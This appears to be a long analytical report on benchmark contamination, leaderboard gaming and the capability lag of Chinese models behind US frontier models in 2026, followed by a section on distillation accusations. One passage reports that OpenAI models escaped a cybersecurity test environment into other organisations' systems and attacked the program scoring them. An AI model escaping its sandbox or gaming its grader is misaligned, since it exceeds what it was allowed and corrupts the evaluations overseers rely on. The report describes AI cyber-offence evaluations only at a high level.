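The evidence that contamination passes through a teacher's text is thin, because it comes from small models and from teachers that researchers contaminated on purpose. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) lists distillation as one way that even an access-restricted test could reach training data, but does not measure such leakage. For now, followers have more reason to worry that their prompts include test questions than that a teacher's answers to other questions carry hidden knowledge of the test.

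### What Qwen remembered

The strongest evidence of memorisation in a widely used model came from a puzzling reinforcement learning result. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics, with random rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500, the 500-problem version of MATH, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when they rewarded correct answers. Rewarding wrong answers raised it by 24.1 points, and rewarding only the format of the answer raised it by 13.8. The three spurious rewards often did nothing for Llama 3 or for Olmo 2, an earlier model from the Allen Institute.

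Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen had already memorized the answers. They gave models the beginning of each test question and let them continue. Qwen2.5-7B completed a MATH-500 question exactly from the fragment "For how many positive integers n > 1 is" and then solved it. Llama 3.1 8B continued the same fragment into a different question. The table gives the percentage of questions that each model completed word for word when given the first 60% of the question's text.

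| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC (competition problems) | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| Minerva Math | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The Qwen2.5 models came out in September 2024, before the last two tests existed. Minerva Math is older than the models, yet they could not complete it, so a test's age alone does not determine whether a model has memorised it. Given only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B produced the right final answer 53.6% of the time, compared with 2.4% for Llama. It is hard to see how a model could do that without prior exposure to the problems.

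Memory is a less certain explanation for why random rewards helped. Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates long arithmetic expressions, which no model could have memorised, and repeated the training on them. Correct rewards produced steady improvement, random rewards made training unstable, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined the model. They concluded that random rewards had only helped Qwen retrieve what it remembered. But an expression whose answer runs to eleven decimal places is very unlike a competition problem, so random rewards may have reinforced a habit that helps with competition problems but not with long arithmetic.

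Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to the cap that keeps each training step small. With random rewards, the cap tends to strengthen whatever the model already does most often. Qwen had a useful habit of reasoning by writing code that it never ran, which appeared in 65% of its answers before training with spurious rewards and in more than 90% afterwards. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) also argues that random rewards can bring out ability a model already has. In its experiments, the outcome of training an Olmo 2 model on strings of random tokens depended sharply on whether an ordinary maths instruction came with them. Qwen and Llama models showed the same pattern. The prompts contained no real problems for the models to recall.

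*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the dispute, reports that the gains from random rewards largely vanished on AIME 2025, which fits the memory explanation. But other researchers have since reported such gains in models outside the Qwen family, and the review calls the question open.

Part of the improvement came from the model learning a chat format. Qwen's base model had never trained on the template that marks the user's and model's turns in a chat, and its accuracy fell sharply when researchers tested it with that template. Much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning only restored the score the model got without the template. Using the lower score as the baseline therefore overstates how much mathematics the model learned.

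These findings also affect how to interpret the results of s1 and LIMO, which fine-tuned a larger Qwen2.5 model on about a thousand examples and tested it on AIME 2024. Wu and colleagues did not test that model, but two smaller models in the same family could complete four and six of the exam's 30 questions from memory. Some of the performance that s1 and LIMO achieved with so few examples may therefore have been recall.

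### Choosing which score to publish

A developer can inflate a score without any leaked questions. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into ratings, on a scale where a model rated R_A beats one rated R_B with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the votes, and a lead of 11 points means winning under 52%.

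*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies privately tested many variants of a model on Chatbot Arena before choosing one to release. Meta tested 27 in the weeks before it launched Llama 4, and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

Private testing inflates scores partly because every rating includes some luck. The researchers entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each rating had a margin of error of about 20 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 10. With errors of that size, the highest-scoring of 27 equally good variants would be overrated by about 20 points on average.

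LMArena, which runs the site, disputed much of this. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, it put the advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said that it shrinks to nothing as new votes come in. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reported far larger figures from its simulation, about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another. LMArena objected that these figures depend on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers had chosen. It also said that any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for, under a policy public since March 2024. However, Singh and colleagues saw no private variants from academic laboratories.

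LMArena is probably right that luck fades, but private testing also lets a developer pick the variant whose style voters like best. New votes do not remove that advantage, even if the model is no better at anything else. LMArena sees this as helping companies find their best models. Willison complained that an earlier reply from the site skipped over the main point, that companies could submit dozens of models and quietly withdraw all but the winner. LMArena has since said it will mark a score as provisional until 2,000 new votes have come in if the developer tested more than ten variants at once.

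Companies also get data from the Arena. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a model on mixtures containing different amounts of this data. Raising its share from zero to 70% lifted the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built to resemble the Arena, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but did little for other tasks. LMArena replied that the result does not show whether real voters would also favor the model, because ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions graded by a language model. The researchers estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models had together received less than a third. If that data does raise ratings, the Arena may overstate frontier models' lead over open-weight ones.

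### How to detect a leak, and how detection fails

Searching for matching text requires the training data, which few developers publish. It also misses most rewordings. When Spiesberger and colleagues applied several published filters to the duplicates they had found, the filters together removed 11% of the CodeForces duplicates and under 1% of the MBPP duplicates. Their reconstruction of the filter Anthropic described for Claude Opus 4.5 removed less than 1% of either set.

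Yang and colleagues proposed a better filter, which finds the training examples closest in meaning to each test question and then uses a strong language model to judge whether they pose the same problem. It caught nearly all the reworded questions in their trials. Someone still has to decide what counts as the same problem, though. For example, Yang and colleagues found pairs of GSM8K training and test questions that differ only in the names and numbers.

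Completion tests like those Wu and colleagues ran require access only to the model. They can miss a leak, because a model trained on reworded questions may not reproduce the original wording. They can also suggest a leak where there was none. Given the first 80% of each AIME 2025 question, Llama 3.1 8B completed three of the 30 word for word, although the model was released months before the exam, presumably because the ends of those questions were easy to guess. A completion rate is most convincing when a test published after the model's release provides a baseline, as in the table above.

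New questions avoid most of these issues, but they take a lot of work to produce and can end up in training data once they are used. Zhang and colleagues collected 2,108 problems and discarded more than 700 to get a usable set. To test commercial models, they had to send the problems through the companies' APIs and trust that nobody would train on them.

Evaluators can use questions with a known date, such as those from each year's AIME, instead of writing new ones. This works only for models whose training ended before that date, and developers do not always disclose when training ended. The tests are also short. If a model can solve 60% of such problems, its score on a 30-question exam has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so a drop from one year's exam to the next may be due to chance or a harder exam.

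Scores can mislead even when a test is private and newly written. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) distinguishes five kinds of contamination and argues that keeping the questions secret prevents only direct leaks. A medical test can be secret even though the published case reports it was built from are in the training data. A question can ask for a prediction about something that had already happened when training ended. It can also follow a pattern so familiar that the model solves it without the reasoning the test was meant to measure. One check for this is to change the names and numbers and see whether the score falls.

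The last kind occurs when models find the answers during the test, by searching the web or by looking through the history of a code repository that already contains the fix. This gets more likely as models become better agents, and filtering the training data can't prevent it. Test designers can't rule it out in advance, because it depends on what a model can reach during a given run. Evaluators have to isolate each run from the internet and read through what the model did.

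### Are distilled models more affected?

Distilled models probably have more inflated scores than other models. Their training data often consists of problems chosen to resemble the tests, and generated text contains many reworded test questions that ordinary filters miss. Distilled models also tend to be weaker than the models they learn from, so the same leaked questions raise their scores more. The Phi models, which Microsoft made partly by distilling OpenAI's models, had some of the most inflated scores in the GSM1k results.

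But the scores of Mistral's models were inflated too, and that study can't separate the effect of distillation from that of size or careless filtering. A fair test would train two students on the same problems, one with a teacher's solutions and one without, and compare their scores on old and new questions. None of the experiments described here did that. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), among others, has compared followers' self-reported scores with their scores on held-out tests. Such comparisons are more direct evidence about the capability gap, although they don't isolate distillation either.

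Frontier developers face the same charges. According to Yang and colleagues, OpenAI acknowledged in its GPT-4 technical report that a quarter of HumanEval was in the model's training data. Singh and colleagues accused OpenAI and Google, among other companies, of benefiting from private testing. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a cybersecurity test environment and into other organisations' systems. Angulo and colleagues report that accounts differ on whether the models obtained an answer key this way. OpenAI initially said they had, while independent investigators found that the models were attacking the program that scored them.

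## How far behind the frontier are the followers?

In 2026, Chinese developers published scores that put their newest models within about two months of the frontier, or level with it on many tests. Evaluators who ran their own tests mostly found a lag of four to eight months. Inflated scores may explain some of the difference, but the choice of test matters at least as much. A follower's model can match frontier models at competition mathematics and still fail at programming jobs or simulated cyberattacks that take many steps.

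### Looking back and looking ahead

A gap in months usually measures how long ago the frontier was at the follower's current level. scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes this backward-looking gap from a forward-looking one, the time the follower will need to reach today's frontier. Forward-looking figures are rarer because they are forecasts.

A follower's lag can mean either the time since the leader passed the follower's present score or the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present score. The two are equal only if both improve at the same steady rate. Suppose a leader gains 20 points a year on some index, a follower gains 15, and the follower is 5 points behind. The leader passed the follower's present score 3 months ago, but the follower will need 4 months to reach the leader's.

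A sudden advance at the frontier increases how far followers have to go without changing their backward-looking gaps. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which Epoch AI places around seven months ahead of the trend on cybersecurity tests. The announcement left followers with much further to go, but it did not alter the dates on which the frontier had passed their levels.

Developers release models at irregular intervals, so a follower's score usually falls between those of two earlier leaders. An analyst can report the lags behind the two leaders as a range, or fit a trend line to each side's best models and measure the distance between the lines. Trend lines depend less on the timing of individual releases, but they can hide a real change of pace.

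### CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4

CAISI, part of the US Commerce Department, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and compared it with American models on nine benchmarks in five fields (CAISI, 2026).

Two of the nine benchmarks were held out. PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, requires a model to rewrite a command-line program in another programming language. The other was the "semi-private" part of ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles that only a few outside organisations may have seen. Among the public tests, CTF-Archive-Diamond draws on 285 difficult hacking puzzles, and the last three in the table come from mathematics competitions. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 mini are OpenAI models, and Opus 4.6 is Anthropic's. Scores are percentages.

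| Field | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |
| Software | SWE-bench Verified | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| Software | PortBench (held out) | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (held out) | 79 | 63 | – | 46 |
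| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |

V4 was within 7 points of GPT-5.5 on six of the benchmarks and trailed by 33 to 39 points on the other three. On GPQA-Diamond, the expert-checked part of GPQA, V4 scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. That small gap doesn't show that the models are nearly equal, because no model could lead V4 by more than 10 points there. On PortBench, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

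Contamination may explain part of the large gaps, since two of the three benchmarks that show them are held out, but it can't explain all of them. The hacking puzzles are public, and V4 did as badly on those. OpenAI's small model also has nearly the same profile as V4, with 73% on the public SWE-bench Verified and 41% on PortBench. A weaker model may fall furthest behind on tests that are still hard, whether or not it has seen the questions on the easier ones.

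### From scores to months

To combine the benchmarks, CAISI used item response theory, a method that examiners developed to compare students who answer questions of different difficulty. Each model i has an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ. The chance that the model solves the task is

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. The fitting procedure finds the abilities and difficulties that best reproduce all the observed successes and failures. CAISI then put the abilities on an Elo scale like Chatbot Arena's, with tasks in place of opponents.

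GPT-5.5 came out at 1,260, Opus 4.6 at 999, V4 at 800 and GPT-5.4 mini at 749. CAISI states that every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task, where the odds are p / (1 − p). The 460 points between GPT-5.5 and V4 therefore multiply the odds by

3^(460/200) ≈ 12.5

A model with 12.5 times V4's odds has a 58% chance at a task where V4 has a 10% chance, and a 93% chance where V4 has 50%. CAISI's later reports give the scale as tenfold for every 400 points, which makes the ratio about 14 rather than 12.5, so the threefold figure is evidently rounded.

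The scores in the table look closer than that because a benchmark mixes tasks of different difficulty. Suppose it has three tasks, and V4's chances of solving them are 99.9%, 50% and 0.1%, which average 50%. A model with 12.5 times the odds on each task would average only about 65%, because both models would almost always solve the first task and rarely solve the last.

CAISI fitted the method to 35 models and 16 benchmarks and drew trend lines through the best American and Chinese models. DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about 8 months earlier. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own technical report, V4 looked roughly equal to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about 2 months old. DeepSeek estimated that it was three to six months behind, a larger gap than those scores suggested.

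V4 tied with GPT-5.5 on one mathematics competition in the table but solved less than half as many hacking puzzles. The formula can't capture this difference because it uses one number for each model's ability, which gives GPT-5.5 the same advantage in odds on every task. Eight months is therefore an average that depends on how the fields are weighted. CAISI weighted the five fields equally, so ARC-AGI-2 counted as much as the three mathematics competitions together. A developer would find almost no lag if it cared mainly about mathematics, but a long one if it wanted a model to port software.

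### Objections to CAISI's tests

The main objection is that PortBench is private. CAISI had not yet published a full description of it, so outsiders couldn't judge whether its tasks were fair or its grading correct. CAISI is also part of the government of one of the competing countries. CAISI tests models from Z.ai, another Chinese developer, and its parent department, Commerce, has put Z.ai on a trade blacklist called the Entity List.

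The test questions may also be less secret from American developers than from Chinese ones. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the agency ran Chinese open-weight models on its own servers but reached OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud-based APIs. The questions therefore left CAISI's servers only when it tested American models. There is no sign that anyone has trained on them, but if someone did, the results would be biased in favour of the American models.

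Test settings can change scores by as much as some of the gaps between models. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied. CAISI's scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, agent software and token limits. CAISI also ran V4 on only a subset of the hacking puzzles and used the fitted model to estimate its results on the rest.

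CAISI committed to its set of benchmarks before seeing the results, so it did not pick the ones on which V4 did badly. It also used the settings DeepSeek recommends and reproduced DeepSeek's published GPQA score, which makes a faulty installation unlikely. The original choice of benchmarks could still have favoured the strengths of American models, and results from other evaluators are a better check on that.

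### GLM-5.2 and a second government's tests

This uneven profile predates V4. CAISI (2025) found that Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese developer Moonshot released in November 2025, slightly beat GPT-5 on one mathematics competition (93.1% against 91.8%) and nearly matched it on MMLU-Pro. But on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, it scored 40.0%, compared with 73.5% for GPT-5.

Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. The company placed the model's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI found its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, then about six months old, and its cybersecurity ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, then about four months old. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% on PortBench, compared with 43.8% for V4 and 80.1% for Mythos Preview.

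The estimated lag fell from eight months for V4 to six in July, but this may not mean the gap narrowed, because the two estimates used different sets of tests. The July results did not include ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 had trailed badly, and CAISI had added ExploitBench, a new cybersecurity test. On PortBench, which was the same test for both models, the scores show no progress from one to the other.

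The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested both models separately, though only on cybersecurity. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts them 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models. The institute's earlier internal tests found a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. These results support CAISI's measurements, although Britain is a close American ally and keeps many of its tests private too.

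The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a web page or breaking a cipher, on which GLM-5.2 performed like the best closed models from four months earlier. The higher figure comes from The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled. On average, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. UK AISI can't tell whether such a model stalls because it lacks a particular hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan.

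The institute thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models, because it did not tune its setup for them. The comparison also leaves out price. A full attempt at the network attack, with 100 million tokens, cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4. Someone who can make many attempts for the same money may care less about a lower average, at least when successful attempts are easy to identify.

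### One model, several gaps

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* gives the model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters. The model beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published and GPT-5.6 Sol, then a week old, on 19. It beat Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos Preview, on 12. scaling01 points out that 24 of the 35 benchmarks tested vision or agent tasks and none tested cybersecurity or very long documents.

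K3 also came third on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. scaling01 puts K3 1.2 to 1.6 months behind the frontier on that index. At the time, agent tasks and short coding problems made up 58% of the index, so scaling01 thinks it measures everyday usefulness more than general ability.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) produced a different estimate. It combines results from more than 50 benchmarks with a method similar to CAISI's, but also estimates how sharply each benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. Epoch AI had not yet published a score for K3, so scaling01 calculated a score of 155.5 from early results, with a 90% confidence interval of 153.9 to 158.2. That put K3 between two OpenAI models released 4.4 and 5.3 months earlier. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven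 months old.

The projected gap is longer. Mythos Preview scores an estimated 161, a level Moonshot would reach in late December 2026 on its current trend, 8.6 months after Mythos Preview's announcement. Chinese models as a group would take 11 months. These projections depend on converting Anthropic's version of the index into Epoch's, and on few data points for each developer.

K3's weakest results came from hacking tests. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used ExploitBench, which covers 41 flaws in the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable version of the engine and has to build the most powerful attack it can. It earns partial credit for milestones such as causing a crash or gaining read access to memory. The last milestone is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program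 on the target.

K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the leading American models averaged 76%. K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 flaws, while the leading American models achieved it on an average of 20. In the simulated network attack, K3 reached step 17 on average and the American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable models in earlier tests had completed it in six and seven.

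UK AISI and CAISI called these results preliminary. They compared K3 with American models whose system-level safeguards they had switched off, and ordinary customers can't use those versions. The test therefore measures how far Moonshot was from building such a model. It is a weaker measure of the difference between what an attacker could get from K3 and from a public American service.

### GLM-5.3 and the limits of a six-month rule

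Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, less than a month after K3, and planned to delay the public release about two weeks for additional security checks, according to KrASIA, an Asian business publication. In Anthropic's analysis, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote that the model resembles Mythos Preview in its "strong capabilities for autonomously building end-to-end cyber exploits". They also cited a September 17 assessment in which CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

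In November, the Republican chairmen of two congressional committees used this to draw the broad conclusion that Chinese models were no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity. Their report, published by the House Homeland Security Committee, described the levels of GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview as comparable. Mythos Preview was a little over four months old when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. If the models are comparable, the forward-looking gap in cybersecurity was about half of what scaling01 had projected for general ability.

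Z.ai's own figures partly support the comparison. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, and CAISI had measured Mythos Preview at 57.2% in July. Z.ai and CAISI ran the test separately, so a difference of 3 points means little. But Mythos Preview was no longer at the frontier, and its successor, Mythos 5, scored 78.0% in Z.ai's comparison. In a six-hour test on another benchmark, Mythos 5 completed 247 attack-building tasks, compared with 130 for GLM-5.3.

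Broader measurements are less dramatic. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reports that GLM-5.3 leads all open-weight models on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, with a score the best closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier. Anthropic had not yet announced Mythos Preview at that point, so GLM-5.3 had not caught up with it on this index. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), the security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could complete 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, but it was still behind the leaders.

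Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and the chairmen were making a case for restrictions on Chinese models, so both had reasons to stress how close GLM-5.3 had come. But the improvement itself is hard to dispute. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that a Japanese government institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 only two months after releasing GLM-5.2, so a gap measured on one ability can go out of date within a single release.

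### The gap in late 2026

Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and planned to release its weights on November 4. It scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's index, up from 44 for K3, and ranked fourth overall, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). Both scores come from a newer version of the index than the one on which K3 ranked third in July. The score of 60 for GLM-5.3 in *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* also comes from an older version, so it doesn't show that GLM-5.3 is the stronger model.

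The ECI has the same problem, because new results can shift the whole scale. In July, scaling01 scored K3 at 155.5 and Fable 5 at 160. An October report by the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, lists them at 158 and 163. Both scores rose by about 3 points although neither model had changed, but the gap between them stayed close to 5 points.

Over a longer period, the gap on this index narrowed and then partly reopened. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* estimates from a chart that the best Chinese model trailed the best American one by about 26 points in September 2023, 3 points in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and 9 points in November 2025. Followers seem to catch up in bursts, then fall back when the leaders advance again.

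K3.1 Pro's results vary widely depending on the ability tested. The table compares it with Claude Opus 5.5, a leading American model, using figures Franzen collected.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Who compared them | K3.1 Pro | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Marathon | Extended coding | Moonshot | 51.7 | 46.3 |
| AutomationBench | Tasks in business software | Artificial Analysis | 73 | 70 |
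| GDP.pdf | Reasoning about documents | Artificial Analysis | 31 | 26 |
| CritPt | Physics | Artificial Analysis | 25 | 32 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many subjects | Artificial Analysis | 52 | 61 |
| Terminal-Bench Science | Scientific computing | Moonshot | 38.1 | 63.3 |

There is no longer a clear lag in coding and office work. K3 scored 13% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, and K3.1 Pro scored 67% three months later. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* emphasises similar strengths in coding, 3D modelling and financial research.

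The largest lag in the table is in scientific computing, where GPT-6 Astra scored higher than Opus, at 68.1%. This result is more convincing than most self-reported ones because Moonshot published it against its own interest. K3.1 Pro improved on K3 by 2 points in physics and 5 on expert questions, much less than at the command line, so skill at operating a computer evidently doesn't bring scientific ability with it.

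The gap in cybersecurity is harder to judge. K3.1 Pro scored 64% on Artificial Analysis's cybersecurity index, up from 41% for K3, but China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot deliberately limited the model's ability to carry out attacks. If K3.1 Pro does badly at building full exploits, as K3 did, the result may reflect that restriction as well as the limits of what Moonshot could achieve.

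## How much of the catching up is due to distillation?

Distillation has probably saved the followers a lot of compute and time, but nobody has shown that it explains most of their progress. American companies and agencies accuse eight Chinese developers of training on the outputs of American models without permission, and Chinese research papers confirm that training on American outputs is common in China. We can now estimate roughly how much text the developers collected, but it is much less clear how much that text improved their models. Opinions range from calling distillation the core of Chinese AI development to calling it a useful extra.

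### The accusations

When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, OpenAI accused the company of obtaining the hidden reasoning traces of OpenAI's models, according to Interconnects. Anthropic made a similar accusation in February 2026, attributing more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each a prompt and a reply, to three companies: 150,000 to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that by April OpenAI had also complained about Chinese companies. Google published a warning about distillation that year too.

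In June, Anthropic told US senators that operators linked to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used about 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). In July, the Trump administration accused Moonshot of building its flagship model with Anthropic's technology. OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distillation at the end of September (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

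The largest figures come from Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Anthropic attributes 151 million exchanges to Alibaba and 23 million to Moonshot between May and July, and 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days of July. It also accuses Zhipu (Z.ai), Xiaomi, MiniMax and SenseTime, and alleges that SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. The June and September counts for Alibaba cover overlapping periods, so they can't be added.

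Anthropic now attributes by far the largest campaign to Alibaba. This weakens Interconnected's suggestion that laboratories inside large companies such as Alibaba had less need for competitors' outputs.

Anthropic says it identified the companies from network addresses, account details and reports from other American firms. Some of the account details matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic holds the logs. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and supports limits on chip sales to China, so it has reasons to stress the scale of the problem. But I doubt Anthropic invented the campaigns, since OpenAI and three US agencies describe similar activity by several of the same companies.

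### Documents and denials

Chinese research papers are better evidence that the practice exists, because the researchers describe it themselves. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them and building 10,750 bilingual examples to train a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers reported using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models.

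These projects are small, and none describes how a company trained its best model, but they show why distillation appeals to developers who are short of processors. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that a team can reuse the answer to one expensive query by keeping it and training on it. The Shanghai researchers also warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

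DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not publicly responded to the accusations when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. Chen and Zhang (2026) report in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* that Alibaba had not answered a request for comment on the June letter.

Beijing responded on the companies' behalf, rejecting the July accusation against Moonshot and insisting that China's AI sector had made its progress independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that in September the commerce ministry called the American claims groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, and threatened countermeasures.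 Defending the technique is not the same as denying that Chinese companies used it on American models.

The ministry's most specific argument was that Chinese models came out around the same time as leading American ones, according to China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026). DeepSeek released its V4 preview on the same day as GPT-5.5, so V4 can't have learned from the public version of GPT-5.5. But CAISI found that V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which had been out for eight months, plenty of time to collect its answers.

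The ministry also said that many American companies distil Chinese models. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) gives the example of Cursor, an American coding tool whose Composer 2 model started from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Cursor continued training a model whose weights Moonshot had published, which is different from distillation, but the example does show that American companies also gain capability from Chinese models.

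### Counting the tokens

Anthropic counted exchanges, not tokens. In Interconnects, Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens for each exchange. On that assumption, Moonshot and MiniMax together used roughly 150 to 400 billion tokens up to February. The table applies the same assumption to all the main counts.

| Developer | Period | Exchanges (millions) | Estimated tokens (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
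| DeepSeek | To February 2026 | 0.15 | 1.5–3.8 |
| Moonshot | To February 2026 | 3.4 | 34–85 |
| MiniMax | To February 2026 | 13 | 130–325 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days, March–April 2026 | 0.4 | 4–10 |
| Alibaba | May–July 2026 | 151 | 1,510–3,775 |
| Moonshot | May–July 2026 | 23 | 230–575 |
| Zhipu | 17 days, June–July 2026 | 3.4 | 34–85 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days, July 2026 | 12.1 | 121–303 |

For comparison, Olmo 3's fine-tuning set holds about 20 billion tokens, and DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models with about 4 billion.

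DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges contained 1.5 to 3.8 billion tokens, between 40% and 95% as much text as it took to distil R1. R1's cold start had needed only a few thousand traces. Lambert called the exchanges negligible for V4, the model DeepSeek was then developing, but the token count alone doesn't support that.

Lambert is probably right that the exchanges had little effect on V4. A set of 150,000 exchanges could be large enough to matter, but by 2026 DeepSeek had its own reasoning models to write traces and no longer needed this kind of text. It also used some of the exchanges to grade answers and to find acceptable replies to politically sensitive questions.

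The February count is also out of date. At July's rate, DeepSeek made another 150,000 exchanges about every four hours. V4 came out in April, so the July exchanges could only have helped later models.

All these token figures may greatly overstate the amount of usable text, because an agent usually resends the whole conversation with each request. Suppose a coding session has 50 requests and each adds 500 tokens. The average exchange then contains about 12,750 tokens, which is within Lambert's range, and the 50 exchanges add up to about 640,000. But the complete transcript is only 25,000 tokens long, so the total is about 25 times too high.

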